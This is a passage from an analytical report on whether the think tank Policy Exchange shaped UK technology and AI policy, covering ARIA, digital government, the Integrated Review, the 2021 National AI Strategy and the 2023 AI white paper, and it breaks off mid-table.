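# Policy Exchange's influence on Conservative technology and AI policy

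## What is Policy Exchange, and who moved between it and government?

Policy Exchange is a centre-right British think tank based in Westminster that publishes policy reports and hosts speeches by politicians, officials and academics. Nick Boles, Francis Maude and Archie Norman founded it in April 2002. Maude and Norman were Conservative MPs, and Boles later became one. They were modernisers, meaning they thought the party had to offer more than strict Thatcherism after losing two general elections badly. Michael Gove, then a journalist, was the first chairman.

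People who had worked or written for Policy Exchange went on to hold senior posts in the Conservative governments of 2010 to 2024. The most senior was Rishi Sunak, who was Prime Minister in 2023 when the government published its white paper on AI regulation and set up the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests the most capable AI models. These careers make it plausible that Policy Exchange influenced British technology and AI policy, but whether it did is hard to establish, partly because several other people and organisations were trying to shape the same decisions.

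### A charity with undisclosed donors

Boles ran Policy Exchange until 2007. Anthony Browne, a journalist, succeeded him and stayed for a little over a year before leaving to join Boris Johnson's team at London's City Hall. Neil O'Brien was director from 2008 to 2012. Dean Godson, a former chief leader writer of the Daily Telegraph who had led the think tank's security unit, took over in 2013 and still runs it. He has also sat in the House of Lords as a Conservative since January 2021.

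Policy Exchange mostly does not disclose who funds it. Transparify, which rated think tanks on financial transparency, classed it as "highly opaque" in 2016, and the rating site Who Funds You? gives it an E, the lowest grade. Some of its reports do name a sponsor, such as the Gates Foundation or the European Climate Foundation, and journalists have traced a 2017 donation from ExxonMobil to its American fundraising arm. Outsiders cannot tell whether technology companies paid for its work on subjects in which those companies had an interest.

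Policy Exchange is also a registered charity. Civil Society's *Regulator assessing complaint about Westminster think tank* (2025) gives its purpose as the "non-partisan advancement of education of the public". An English charity may argue for policy changes that support its purpose, but may not exist for a political purpose or back a party. In October 2025 Good Law Project, a campaigning legal group, sent the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, a 27-page complaint that Policy Exchange was breaking charity law. Civil Society's *Charity Commission opens case into Policy Exchange* (2025) reported on 13 November that the commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, which means it is examining concerns, not that it has found wrongdoing. Earlier that month the commission had closed its case into the Institute of Economic Affairs, another think tank that Good Law Project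 had raised concerns about, after giving it guidance.

Six months later, in May, Good Law Project sent the commission a second letter, *Complaint about misconduct and/or mismanagement by the Trustees of Policy Exchange Limited* (2026), complaining that it had heard nothing about progress or outcome. The commission appears to have published no outcome since.

The same letter drew the regulator's attention to Project 2029, a programme that Policy Exchange had announced a week earlier to prepare plans for "a radical reforming Government". The programme's list of questions includes which key roles in government and the public sector must go to "allies", and what kind of people those roles require. Policy Exchange describes the programme as cross-party, which Good Law Project calls bogus. Good Law Project is an adversary of Policy Exchange, and the programme began two years after the Conservatives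 left office. Still, the question about allies is decent evidence that Policy Exchange's staff expect policy to depend on who holds key posts as well as on the quality of published papers.

Such moves between charities and government are not improper in themselves, and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, has said so. Its *Yes political think tanks deserve their charitable status* (2024) cites David Miliband, the former Labour foreign secretary who went to run the International Rescue Committee, and Stuart Andrew, then the charities minister, who had once worked for the British Heart Foundation.

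### Four tests of influence

In this report, Policy Exchange influenced a policy if the policy would have been different, or would have come later, without it. Policy Exchange has published on almost every subject a government deals with, so under a looser definition almost any policy would count as influenced. It is not enough that Policy Exchange agreed with a policy or that its staff knew people in government.

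Nobody can rerun the years in question without Policy Exchange in them, so the evidence has to be indirect. It comes down to four tests:

- Timing: did Policy Exchange put the idea forward before the government committed itself?
- Text: do official documents cite Policy Exchange's work or copy its wording?
- Office: did a former Policy Exchange person hold the relevant post?
- Testimony: do people who took part in the decision credit Policy Exchange?

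None of these is decisive alone. Timing is more useful for ruling influence out than for establishing it, since think tanks often publish what ministers and their advisers already have in mind. In December 2019, for example, Policy Exchange published *Whitehall Reimagined*, a paper on civil service reform that used Dominic Cummings as a source. Cummings was by then Johnson's chief adviser in No 10, the Prime Minister's office. Anyone going by dates alone would credit the think tank with reforms that followed the paper, even though some of the thinking had come from No 10.

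The easiest link to show is that people from Policy Exchange have held government office, but on its own this is the weakest evidence of influence. Matching wording in a report and a government policy is harder to explain away, though officials also borrow without citing, and sometimes cite a report to support a decision they have already taken. Testimony is the most direct evidence but also the most likely to be distorted by politeness, because ministers who speak at a think tank's event tend to praise the host.

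### Who moved, and into which posts

"Alumnus" here means someone whom Policy Exchange employed or who held a formal post there. People who only wrote or spoke for it are called authors or speakers. Two of the moves below were to special adviser posts. Special advisers are political appointees who advise ministers and are exempt from the civil service's impartiality rule.

| Person | Role at Policy Exchange | Posts in government | Technology or AI in the brief? |
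|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Gove | First chairman, from 2002 | Cabinet posts including education (2010–14), justice (2015–16), the Cabinet Office (2019–21) and housing (2021–22, 2022–24) | Partly: the Cabinet Office oversaw the government's own digital services |
| Nick Boles | First director, 2002–07 | Planning minister (2012–14), skills minister (2014–16) | No |
| Francis Maude | Co-founder, 2002 | Minister for the Cabinet Office (2010–15), trade minister (2015–16) | Yes: digital government |
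| Neil O'Brien | Director, 2008–12 | Special adviser to George Osborne, the Chancellor, from November 2012; later an MP and junior minister | No |
| Munira Mirza | Editor of an essay collection, *Culture Vultures*, 2006 | Head of the No 10 Policy Unit (2019–22) | Only as part of a brief covering domestic policy in general |
| John Bew | Head of the Britain in the World project, until 2019 | Special adviser on foreign affairs in No 10, from 2019 | Partly, through the 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy |
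| Rishi Sunak | Head of a research unit, 2014; author of reports in 2014 and 2017 | Local government minister (2018–19), Treasury posts (2019–22), Prime Minister (2022–24) | Yes, as Prime Minister |
| Gabriel Milland | Staff, until 2011 | Head of news at the education department, from 2011 | No |
| Liam Booth-Smith | No post confirmed | Adviser to the housing secretary from 2018, then in No 10 and the Treasury; Sunak's chief of staff in No 10 (2022–24) | Only as part of a general brief |

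Of the people who moved between Policy Exchange and government, Sunak matters most for AI policy. Policy Exchange's published history of itself lists him as an author and mentions no post, but he headed its Black and Minority Ethnic Research Unit in 2014. That makes him an alumnus, though his time there was brief, as he entered Parliament the following year. The unit's main product was *A Portrait of Modern Britain*, a handbook on the country's ethnic minorities that Sunak wrote with Saratha Rajeswaran, using census, survey and polling data. His second report, *Undersea Cables: Indispensable, Insecure*, came out in 2017, when he was a backbench MP, and covered the vulnerability of the seabed cables that carry most international internet traffic. This was the closest his work for Policy Exchange came to technology policy, and it was about protecting physical infrastructure. Neither publication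 gave him a position on AI that he could have taken into Downing Street.

Booth-Smith is the person most likely to be mistaken for a Policy Exchange alumnus. He had spent two years running Localis, a think tank on local government. According to a New Statesman (2023) profile of Sunak's team, Theresa May's reshuffle of April 2018 came "before he could" move up to a directorship at Policy Exchange, and he instead became a policy adviser to the new housing secretary, James Brokenshire. This probably means he had the Policy Exchange job lined up but never started it. The only evidence is that one sentence, but nothing contradicts it, so he does not count as an alumnus.

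Mirza's case is less clear-cut. She appears in Policy Exchange's history as the editor of a book on arts funding, written more than a decade before she ran the Policy Unit. In between, she was one of Johnson's deputy mayors in London for a long period. Her closeness to Johnson is a simpler explanation of her appointment than her time with the think tank.

Few of these jobs had much to do with technology. Maude is the only person in the table with a sustained technology brief, and it covered government websites and data, years before AI became a political subject. Mirza and Sunak had some authority over technology because their jobs covered nearly everything in government. None of the nine was ever the minister for AI or a specialist technology adviser.

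Even at the education department under Gove, Policy Exchange's first chairman, few of the people around him seem to have come from the think tank. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The Cummings and goings of Michael Gove's special advisers* profiled seven people who worked for or around him and gave a Policy Exchange background for only one, Milland, who ran the press office. Henry de Zoete, later an adviser on AI, had come from a different think tank, Reform. The profiles are short and may leave things out, but they suggest that Gove's team was drawn from lobbying firms, newspapers and several think tanks, including Policy Exchange and its competitors.

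### What a shared career can and cannot show

People who move from a think tank into government can influence policy because they bring prepared arguments and contacts from years of work on a subject, and a minister in a hurry will often use them. Their former colleagues may also find it easier to get a meeting. A think tank also gives a party in opposition somewhere to employ future advisers, which was very useful to the Conservatives between 2002 and 2010.

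People who move between Policy Exchange and government were usually Conservatives before they joined the think tank. If a centre-right minister and a centre-right think tank both want lighter regulation, the most likely reason is their shared party tradition. A minister's past job at the think tank is evidence of its influence only if the idea is distinctive enough that the minister probably would not have reached it otherwise.

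Think-tank staff who enter government also don't always get their ideas adopted. Will Tanner co-founded Onward, a rival to Policy Exchange, in 2018 and argued there for higher taxes on expensive property. In 2022 he attacked the Conservative leadership candidates, including Sunak, for their obsession with tax cuts. He then became deputy chief of staff for policy to Sunak, a fiscal conservative whom the New Statesman called his antithesis. Onward would look influential if judged by the post Tanner held, but in the magazine's judgement Sunak ignored levelling up, the cause Tanner cared about most. In Booth-Smith's case, his own views reportedly changed. Cummings picked him in 2020 to lead a joint economic unit that was supposed to give No 10 more control over the Treasury, but a former colleague told the magazine that he had been won over to "Treasury orthodoxy" instead.

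Personal connections are even weaker evidence of influence, and they are common in Westminster. Eleanor Shawcross, who ran Sunak's Policy Unit, is married to Simon Wolfson, the businessman who sponsors the £250,000 Wolfson Economics Prize and launched it in partnership with Policy Exchange. Their marriage doesn't show which policies, if any, the think tank influenced through that connection.

People also moved from government to Policy Exchange. Lord Sedwill, Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service until 2020, chaired a Policy Exchange project on regulation in 2021. Policy Exchange's commission on reforming government included Nick Macpherson, formerly the top official at the Treasury, and Nicky Morgan, who had been in the cabinet until early 2020. William Shawcross, who chaired the Charity Commission from 2012 to 2018, has been a senior fellow. Serving ministers wrote forewords to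 its papers. People like these give Policy Exchange a good sense of what officials are already planning. This helps it publish proposals shortly before the government adopts something similar, which looks just like influence from the outside.

### Policy Exchange's own scorecard

Policy Exchange calls itself the country's leading think tank and traces a long list of government actions to its papers. The list starts with its first paper, *Going Local*, which proposed elected police commissioners ten years before the coalition government introduced them. Not all of these claims are about cause. Policy Exchange says that a 2004 paper on school choice "led to" free schools, but it says only that a 2020 paper on the Indo-Pacific "presaged" a government review, which means the paper came first.

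The most recent tally covers the manifestos for the general election of July 2024, in which Policy Exchange counted 72 "policy wins":

| Party | "Policy wins" |
|---|---|
| Conservative | 35 |
| Labour | 22 |
| Liberal Democrat | 10 |
| Reform | 5 |

More than half of the wins, meaning matches between a paper and a manifesto promise, are outside the Conservative manifesto. This supports Policy Exchange's claim to reach across parties, but it also makes the count weaker evidence that Policy Exchange caused the promises. When four competing parties make promises that resemble its proposals, some of the resemblance must come from ideas that were in general circulation. The Conservatives lost the election, so their 35 promises never became their policy in office.

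Policy Exchange says its work dominated in four areas: health and social care with 23 wins, crime and justice with 12, housing with 11 and education with 10. The remaining 16 of its 72 wins cover everything else, from energy and defence to the economy and technology. Even if all 16 had been about technology, which is very unlikely, technology would have made up only 22 per cent of the total. By its own account, then, Policy Exchange mainly influenced domestic public services.

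### A success to measure against: housing design

One claim on Policy Exchange's list is well supported. In June 2018 it published *Building More, Building Beautiful*, a report co-written by the philosopher Roger Scruton. The report argued that people resist new housing partly because so much of it is ugly, and that building in styles residents liked would reduce opposition, make building less risky and lead to more homes. A poll of more than 5,000 people showed which styles they preferred. Later that year the government announced a Building Better, Building Beautiful Commission to advise ministers on how to encourage good design, with Scruton as its first chair.

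The report appeared some months before the commission, which is consistent with it having influenced the government. The stronger evidence is that the government used half of the report's title in the commission's name. A man who had helped write the report led the commission. Policy Exchange says the report's argument also entered the National Planning Policy Framework, which guides planning decisions in England. Theresa May commended the report in a speech at Policy Exchange the month it appeared, and The Economist called the policy the "brainchild of Policy Exchange".

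One weakness in this case is that Brokenshire, the housing secretary, wrote the report's foreword. He was already sympathetic before it came out, so its publication cannot have won him over. He might have acted on design anyway, but it is much harder to believe that he would have set up this commission, under this name and this chair, if Policy Exchange had never written the report. That is enough to meet the strict definition. However, the commission was an advisory body, and its creation does not show that it led to better-looking houses.

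Policy Exchange alumni had little to do with it. Sunak was then a junior minister in the housing department, but his brief was local government, and Brokenshire had not held a post at Policy Exchange. The evidence is that officials took up a specific proposal within months, in recognisable words, with its author in charge. To be as convincing, a claim about technology or AI policy would need a similar proposal, distinctive enough to recognise in a government document.

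## How far did Policy Exchange shape digital, research and security policy?

In technology, Policy Exchange's work on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research that Parliament created in 2022, comes closest to such a proposal. Policy Exchange says its essay collection *Visions of ARPA* "provided a blueprint" for the agency, which is a claim to have worked out a design rather than to have had the idea first. For most of the technology and security policies linked to Policy Exchange, the extent of its influence depends on whether it had the idea, worked out the design, or gave a minister somewhere to publish or speak, which rarely changes a policy on its own.

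### Who had the idea for ARIA?

ARIA is modelled on ARPA, now DARPA, which the American government set up inside the Pentagon in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. ARPA funded much of the early work behind the internet. The agency hires programme managers for a few years each and lets them decide whom to fund, whereas most research funders ask panels of scientists to judge proposals.

People had been proposing a British ARPA for well over a decade. Two of the seven sets of contributors to Mansfield and Owen's *Visions of ARPA* mention earlier calls. A 2006 report for the CBI, the employers' organisation, concluded that Britain needed such a body, and the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology recommended one in 2016. Gove promised a British DARPA when he ran for the Conservative leadership that year, according to Civil Service World's *Government must 'embrace failure'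 with high-risk research agency, think tank says*. He had been Policy Exchange's first chairman, but the idea more likely came from Dominic Cummings, his former adviser at the education department. Cummings complained in 2017 that the Cabinet Office had "swatted aside" the idea in 2014, when Francis Maude, a co-founder of Policy Exchange, was the minister in charge there.

Cummings campaigned hardest for the idea, writing about it on his blog in 2017, in a 47-page essay in 2018 and again in March 2019. On 21 July 2019, days before becoming Prime Minister, Boris Johnson went to Cummings's house to ask him to work in No 10. Cummings set four conditions, including, as quoted by the New Statesman, "create some [D]arpa-like entity". He told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that nobody else was in the room when Johnson agreed. By September he was discussing the plan with academics in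 Downing Street, according to *Visions of ARPA*, the research network CLOSER's summary of the later essay collection.

The Queen's Speech of October 2019 promised a new funding agency, and in November, during the election campaign, the Conservatives pledged it £800 million over five years. Policy Exchange published its collection on 28 January 2020. By then, Mansfield and Owen wrote, the commitment was "unambiguous" and the overall budget settled. They also noted that people often traced the plan to Cummings. Emma Salisbury (2020), in *A British Advanced Research Projects Agency?*, called the agency his "brainchild" and treated the Policy Exchange report as support for his position.

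Policy Exchange did not originate ARIA. Cummings had a strong incentive to exaggerate his own role when he spoke to MPs, but the dates of his blog posts and of the government's announcements support his account.

### Who designed it?

The claim about design deserves more consideration, because in January 2020 the government had settled very little beyond the agency's funding. It had not said how the agency would choose projects, whether it would have set missions, or how it would relate to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Mansfield and Owen made ten recommendations. Ministers gave their answers in a policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, in March 2021, and the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* put some of them into law.

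| *Visions of ARPA*, January 2020 | ARIA's design, 2021–22 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert project managers, typically on three-year contracts, choose what to fund | Programme managers on terms of three to five years choose what to fund | Yes |
| A manager needs only two approvals, from an office head and the director | A worked example has the same two approvals | Yes, as an illustration |
| Most projects will fall short, and the agency should accept this | Most programmes may fail; the Act lets ARIA favour research with a high risk of failure | Yes |
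| The agency does no research itself | ARIA mainly funds others, but the Act lets it do its own research | Mostly |
| Technology 10 to 15 years from use, not basic research | Everything from the edge of pure science to commercial development | Only in part |
| Two to four missions, which the science minister sets | Ministers do not set the research focus | No |
| Government creates a strong source of demand for the results | No single customer; ARIA may form links with several departments | Loosely |
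| A diagram of the agency shows £250–300 million a year | £800 million in total, the figure from the 2019 campaign | No |

The recommendations the government adopted mostly describe how DARPA already worked. William Bonvillian, an MIT lecturer, drew largely on the agency's own publications when he set out its rules in his essay for the collection: short-term managers with real authority, no laboratories, and tolerance of failure. Officials could read the same material, and the policy statement mentions conversations with American counterparts. Others in Britain were asking for much the same thing. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *A new UK research funding agency*, for example, called for flexible funding and a high appetite for risk.

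The closest match between Policy Exchange's proposal and the government's is the need for only two approvals. Mansfield and Owen wanted managers to need the agreement of only their office head and the director. The UK government gave the hypothetical example of an engineer with £20 million to develop a flying personal transport device, who needs approval only from her office director and the chief executive. An official may well have taken this from Policy Exchange, but DARPA also has office directors under a single director, so the official may have had DARPA in mind instead. The rule does not appear in the Act.

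The differences between Policy Exchange and Cummings are more revealing. Mansfield and Owen wanted the science minister to choose the agency's missions and review them every five years. Cummings admired the early ARPA for having, in a phrase he quoted, "visions rather than goals". Civil Service World's *Dominic Cummings rails against Treasury for 'horrific' impact on science funding* reported that he told MPs the new agency needed "extreme freedom" from ministers. The government left ministers out of choosing the research focus, although the idea of missions had wider support. The Commons committee recommended a small number of mission areas, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *House of Commons Science and Technology Committee parliamentary inquiry* (2020), and writers from the innovation foundation Nesta argued in The Conversation for a single public mission such as tackling climate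 change.

The agency's relationship with UKRI followed a similar course. Policy Exchange saw good arguments both for and against putting the agency inside UKRI, and did not take a side. Jo Johnson, a former science minister and the Prime Minister's brother, argued for it in his essay. According to Wonkhe's *Dominic Cummings on ARIA and research funding*, Cummings thought the agency would not be worth creating if it had even a remote association with UKRI. The government set ARIA up as an independent body. Cummings had left No 10 four months before the policy statement appeared, so he did not dictate it, but the result is much closer to what he wanted than to Policy Exchange's position.

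Some of ARIA's most distinctive legal features have no equivalent in Policy Exchange's ten recommendations. The agency is exempt from freedom of information law, which worried MPs, according to a House of Lords briefing on the bill. Ministers also cannot dissolve it within ten years of the Act. Policy Exchange had also wanted to protect the agency from short-term politics, but through cross-party support.

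Official documents do not credit Policy Exchange. The policy statement cites a Nesta report on prizes. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) trace the policy through the December 2019 Queen's Speech, a research roadmap of July 2020 and the Commons inquiry. The Science and Technology Committee's *A new UK research funding agency* (2020) lists two of the essayists, Jo Johnson and the physicist Richard Jones, as witnesses on the same day, so Policy Exchange could have had an indirect influence through the inquiry. But MPs had reason to call a former science minister and a specialist in innovation policy anyway. Both men had favoured starting the agency inside UKRI in their essays, and the government set it up outside UKRI.

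The office test adds little. Rishi Sunak, a Policy Exchange alumnus, announced the £800 million as Chancellor in March 2020, but he was funding an agency his party had promised months earlier. On testimony, the science minister, Chris Skidmore, responded to the report by saying he hoped to have the agency running that year, but he did not credit Policy Exchange with any part of the plan. There is also no sign that the report sped up the plan, since the 2022 Act gave ARIA its research functions only from 25 January 2023.

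Policy Exchange produced a useful guide to a decision that Johnson and Cummings had already made. The guide may have supplied a detail about approvals, but nothing suggests that ARIA would have been materially different, or set up later, without it.

### The free-market case against ARIA

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the whole idea. In *No to ARPA*, which it published after the March 2020 Budget, Terence Kealey argued that ARPA's admirers have their history wrong. By his account, Xerox's private laboratory, PARC, developed the mouse, the laser printer and the graphical interface after Congress had restricted ARPA to defence work and many ARPA-funded researchers had moved to Xerox.

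Kealey also attacked the economic argument for public funding, which is that companies underinvest in research because rivals can copy the results cheaply. He cited a study of 48 products in which copying cost on average 65 per cent as much as the original innovation. Copying companies also need research staff who understand the work, which adds to the cost. He concluded that companies have enough reason to pay for research themselves, and that state spending on it does not raise growth.

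The history is less damaging to ARPA than Kealey suggests. If PARC's best people had been doing ARPA-funded work, the public agency helped to produce the skills that Xerox benefited from. Kealey also misdescribed *Visions of ARPA* as arguing for a vast investment in "pure, undirected science", when Mansfield and Owen had said that the agency should not focus on basic research. His most striking figure comes from a Pentagon review, which found that only 2 of the 700 research events behind twenty weapons systems were pure science. That finding fits Mansfield and Owen's position rather well. It is a better argument against the government's version of the agency, which was supposed to back basic research as well.

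The dispute shows that a Conservative government would not have created ARIA as a matter of course, because free-market Conservatives had a principled case against it. Somebody had to push for the agency, and Cummings did so from inside No 10.

### Digital services and the "eight great technologies"

Maude's best-known work in government was the Government Digital Service, a central team in the Cabinet Office that rebuilt public services online. It grew out of a review he commissioned from Martha Lane Fox, the co-founder of Lastminute.com and the government's digital champion. In 2010 she recommended replacing the many departmental websites with a single one and giving a central team control over it. Maude set up the service in 2011, and it launched GOV.UK the following year. He also brought in Liam Maxwell, who had led a 2010 paper for a different group on cutting the cost of government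 IT.

*Smaller, Better, Faster, Stronger*, Policy Exchange's main report on digital government, came out in 2013, when the Government Digital Service was already well established. The only evidence that points to Policy Exchange is that Maude, who set up the service, had helped to found the think tank nine years earlier. Policy Exchange does not list the service among its achievements. Lane Fox's review is enough to explain why the service was created, and there is no good case that Policy Exchange influenced it.

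*Eight Great Technologies* is a clearer example of Policy Exchange providing a platform for a minister. David Willetts, the science minister, published it as a Policy Exchange pamphlet in January 2013. It named fields in which he thought Britain could lead, including big data and robotics, and argued that government should help bring technologies from the laboratory to the market. George Osborne, the Chancellor, had already presented the eight fields in a speech to the Royal Society in November 2012.

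Willetts later wrote, in his essay for Mansfield and Owen, that he had drawn on work by the government's innovation agency, the research councils and the office of the chief scientist for the list. Neil O'Brien left Policy Exchange to advise Osborne in the same month as the Royal Society speech, but this is little evidence that Policy Exchange shaped the list, since public bodies had done the groundwork. Willetts chose the technologies as a minister, and Policy Exchange probably helped him reach a wider audience by publishing the list.

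### Whitehall reform and security

*Government Reimagined* (2021) was the final report of Policy Exchange's commission on reforming government. Policy Exchange records that Gove, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, welcomed it. In June 2021 ministers and senior officials signed a Declaration on Government Reform that covered similar ground, including better use of data and more specialists in the civil service. But Gove had set out much of this agenda in a lecture in June 2020, and the government had announced the Central Digital and Data Office in January 2021. His welcome shows that he agreed with the commission, but not that it changed his mind.

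The claim about net assessment is stronger. Net assessment means comparing a country's long-term strengths and weaknesses with those of its rivals, and the Pentagon has had an office for it since 1973. In 2018 Policy Exchange's *A Question of Power* urged Britain to adopt the method. In March 2021 the Ministry of Defence announced a Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. Policy Exchange says this "fully implemented" its recommendations.

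The report came before the ministry's announcement, the subject was a specialised one in Britain, and John Bew, who had run Policy Exchange's foreign policy programme, was in No 10 at the time. But the ministry could have taken the method and the name from the Pentagon, and the claim of full implementation is Policy Exchange's own. It is plausible that Policy Exchange brought the decision forward, more so than with ARIA, but without an account from someone at the ministry this remains a guess. The office tests defence plans and assumptions and does not make technology policy.

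Bew is the best example of an alumnus influencing policy from a government post. Policy Exchange describes him as the lead author of the Integrated Review, the government's security and foreign policy strategy of March 2021. The review made strategic advantage through science and technology the first of its four objectives. It said that by 2030 Britain should have a leading edge in critical areas such as AI, and asked officials to decide for each important technology whether Britain should own it, develop it with allies or buy access to it.

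These ideas had other sources in government. The research roadmap of July 2020 had already set out the ambition to make Britain a "science superpower", according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, and Cummings had made doubling the science budget another of his conditions for joining Johnson. The clearest sign of Policy Exchange's influence on the review is in foreign policy, where the review announced an Indo-Pacific "tilt" a few months after Policy Exchange published *A Very British Tilt*. There is no comparable link between the review's passages on AI and anything Policy Exchange had written. Bew may have helped give technology its prominent place in the review, but he would have done so as the Prime Minister's adviser, with the science superpower agenda already in place.

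## Did Policy Exchange shape the 2021 AI strategy or the 2023 AI white paper?

Policy Exchange probably did not shape the 2021 AI strategy or the 2023 AI white paper. It seems to have had no proposals for regulating AI before the government published the white paper in March 2023, and other people and organisations can account for nearly everything in both documents. The case for Policy Exchange's influence has to be indirect and depends on a project about regulation in general.

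### What there was to adopt

Policy Exchange's published history of its achievements lists dozens of reports, none of them about AI. The list is selective and may leave out shorter pieces. But Policy Exchange readily claims credit for government policy. In the same history, for example, it says that ministers adopted its proposals in the planning white paper of August 2020, but it does not claim credit for the National AI Strategy or the AI white paper.

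Policy Exchange's other technology work dealt only briefly with subjects related to AI. David Willetts's 2013 pamphlet named big data and robotics as fields to support, and the 2021 commission on government reform wanted Whitehall to use data better. Both offered little guidance on how to regulate AI.

The nearest thing to a relevant proposal came from the Re-engineering Regulation project, chaired by Lord Sedwill, the former Cabinet Secretary. Stephen Booth ran the project and wrote its two main papers. In November 2021, *Re-engineering Regulation Project* (Booth, 2021) surveyed the subject and mostly posed questions. It treated AI as one new technology among several, alongside gene editing and advanced robotics.

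Booth (2022) followed with recommendations in *Re-engineering Regulation*, published that August. He called the regulation of new technologies "an important debate" but concentrated on how regulators should keep up as the firms they already oversee go digital, and how they could use digital tools themselves. He recommended, for instance, that every regulator publish a plan for digitising its work, including any use of AI. The white paper was instead about how regulators should regulate AI.

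### Where the National AI Strategy came from

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* came out in September 2021, two months before the first of Booth's papers, so neither paper can have influenced it. The strategy's three pillars are to invest in the skilled people, data, computing power and finance that AI developers need over the long term, to spread the use of AI to every sector and region, and to govern AI in a way that encourages innovation and protects the public.

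The government had been pursuing these aims for years. In 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, reviewed the British AI industry for the government. In April 2018 the government and industry agreed the AI Sector Deal, worth nearly £1 billion. Under the deal the government set up the Office for AI, a team of officials responsible for AI policy across government, and the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that Hall joined.

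In January 2021 the AI Council's *AI Roadmap*, which built explicitly on the 2017 review, made 16 recommendations. The main one was for a national AI strategy, which the government published eight months later.

| Pillar of the strategy | What the AI Council had recommended | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Sustained public funding, a bigger national role for the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and a ten-year skills programme | A national research programme with the institute as its hub, and continued support for existing fellowships and courses |
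| Wider use | Help for start-ups, and more AI in business, public services, health and climate policy | A programme for sectors that had been slow to adopt AI, and work on health, net zero and public procurement |
| Governance | Flexible rules, capable regulators, technical standards and public scrutiny of automated decisions | A white paper on regulation, a pilot AI Standards Hub and work on algorithmic transparency |

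The UK government said the AI Council had played "a central role in gathering evidence" for the strategy and credited it with particular findings, such as a shortage of finance for AI companies that had outgrown their first rounds of investment. The timing, the text and the government's statements together make a very strong case that the council influenced the strategy.

Even so, the council may have been recommending some things that officials already wanted. The Office for AI served as its secretariat. At the council's meeting on 3 December 2020, officials described strategy work already under way across government, and the Roadmap was said to be influencing policy even before its publication (AI Council, 2020). The council also didn't get everything it asked for. It thought demand justified five to ten times as many training places as the 2017 review had proposed, but the government mostly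 promised to continue existing schemes.

Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, and Nadine Dorries, the digital secretary, signed the strategy's foreword. Dorries had been in the job for about a week, so her predecessor, Oliver Dowden, had been in charge during most of the preparation. Kwarteng's predecessor, Alok Sharma, had thanked the council for its advice at the December meeting, which Tim Cook, the acting head of the Office for AI, also attended. None of the five appears to have held a post at Policy Exchange, and the government's account of how it developed the strategy does not mention the think tank.

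### The one personal link

Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom, sat on the AI Council while it was writing the Roadmap. In 2021 she also chaired Policy Exchange's commission on government reform, and by that November she was the think tank's deputy chair. Her seat on the council was advisory, but it put her closer to the strategy than anyone else from Policy Exchange.

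However, she was one of 20 members and had other reasons to be there. The Roadmap lists her as a board member of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI. ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* also gave that affiliation and did not mention Policy Exchange. The December minutes record her as present but attribute no remark or proposal to her.

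The council also drew on many other people. More than 450 had answered its call for contributors, and the Roadmap names several dozen of them, including Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. It names nobody as a representative of Policy Exchange. The think tank also had hardly any ideas about AI that Hodgson could have passed on.

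### How the white paper was meant to work

In the 2021 strategy, the UK government promised a white paper on AI regulation within about six months, but it took eighteen. Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, presented the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, to Parliament on 29 March 2023.

The government did not propose an AI law or an AI regulator. It proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields:

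- AI systems should be safe, secure and dependable.
- Organisations should be suitably open about the AI they use and able to explain it.
- AI should treat people fairly.
- Organisations should oversee their AI systems and answer for them.
- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Regulators would look at how someone was using AI, not at the technology itself. For example, a chatbot carries little risk when it summarises a long article but could do serious harm when it gives medical advice.

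The principles would have no legal force at first, because ministers thought that rigid rules could hold back innovation and soon go out of date. The government expected to later require regulators by law to have "due regard" to them, but would drop this plan if the voluntary system worked well enough.

Under this design, a dozen regulators could interpret the same five principles differently. To address this, the government planned a set of central functions, which it would run itself at first. Officials would monitor how well the system worked, assess risks across the economy, look out for new developments, support trials of new products, advise businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those of other countries.

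### Who supplied the parts

The idea of leaving AI to existing regulators was several years old. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had concluded that general AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage, and that regulators in each sector were best placed to deal with AI. The AI Council's Roadmap similarly called for sector expertise combined with closer contact between regulators. But it went further than the white paper on legislation and suggested a Public Interest Data Bill that would make automated decisions more transparent, give the public a say in them and allow penalties.

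On 18 July 2022 the government published a policy paper that contained most of the 2023 white paper's design. It proposed six principles and what the white paper later called a "small coordination layer". Existing regulators would apply the principles, at first without new legislation. Officials then asked for views, received more than 130 responses and met 39 stakeholders.

Booth's recommendations came out in August 2022, after the policy paper, so they were too late to have suggested the basic design. Any effect they had should show up in what the government changed between July 2022 and March 2023.

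None of the four main changes shows evidence of Policy Exchange's influence. The government merged two overlapping principles on safety and security, reducing the number of principles from six to five. It expanded the central functions because respondents had, in its words, "argued strongly for greater central coordination". It planned the legal duty after some regulators, companies and academics asked for better enforcement.

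The fourth change was a regulatory sandbox for AI, a scheme in which regulators jointly help companies test new products and bring them to market. Vallance had recommended it earlier that month in a review of how to regulate digital technologies, and Donelan credited him in her foreword. The sandbox is the white paper's clearest example of one person's proposal becoming policy.

Rishi Sunak's time at Policy Exchange is also little evidence that the think tank shaped the 2023 white paper. He was Prime Minister when it came out, but he kept a design he had inherited from an earlier policy paper. That paper appeared two weeks after he resigned as Chancellor on 5 July 2022, while he was out of government.

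### A resemblance to Re-engineering Regulation

Policy Exchange could still have influenced the white paper less directly, by changing how ministers thought about regulation in general. Booth's final report has much in common with the white paper, as the table shows.

| AI white paper, March 2023 | Booth's final report, August 2022 | Where else the idea appears |
|---|---|---|
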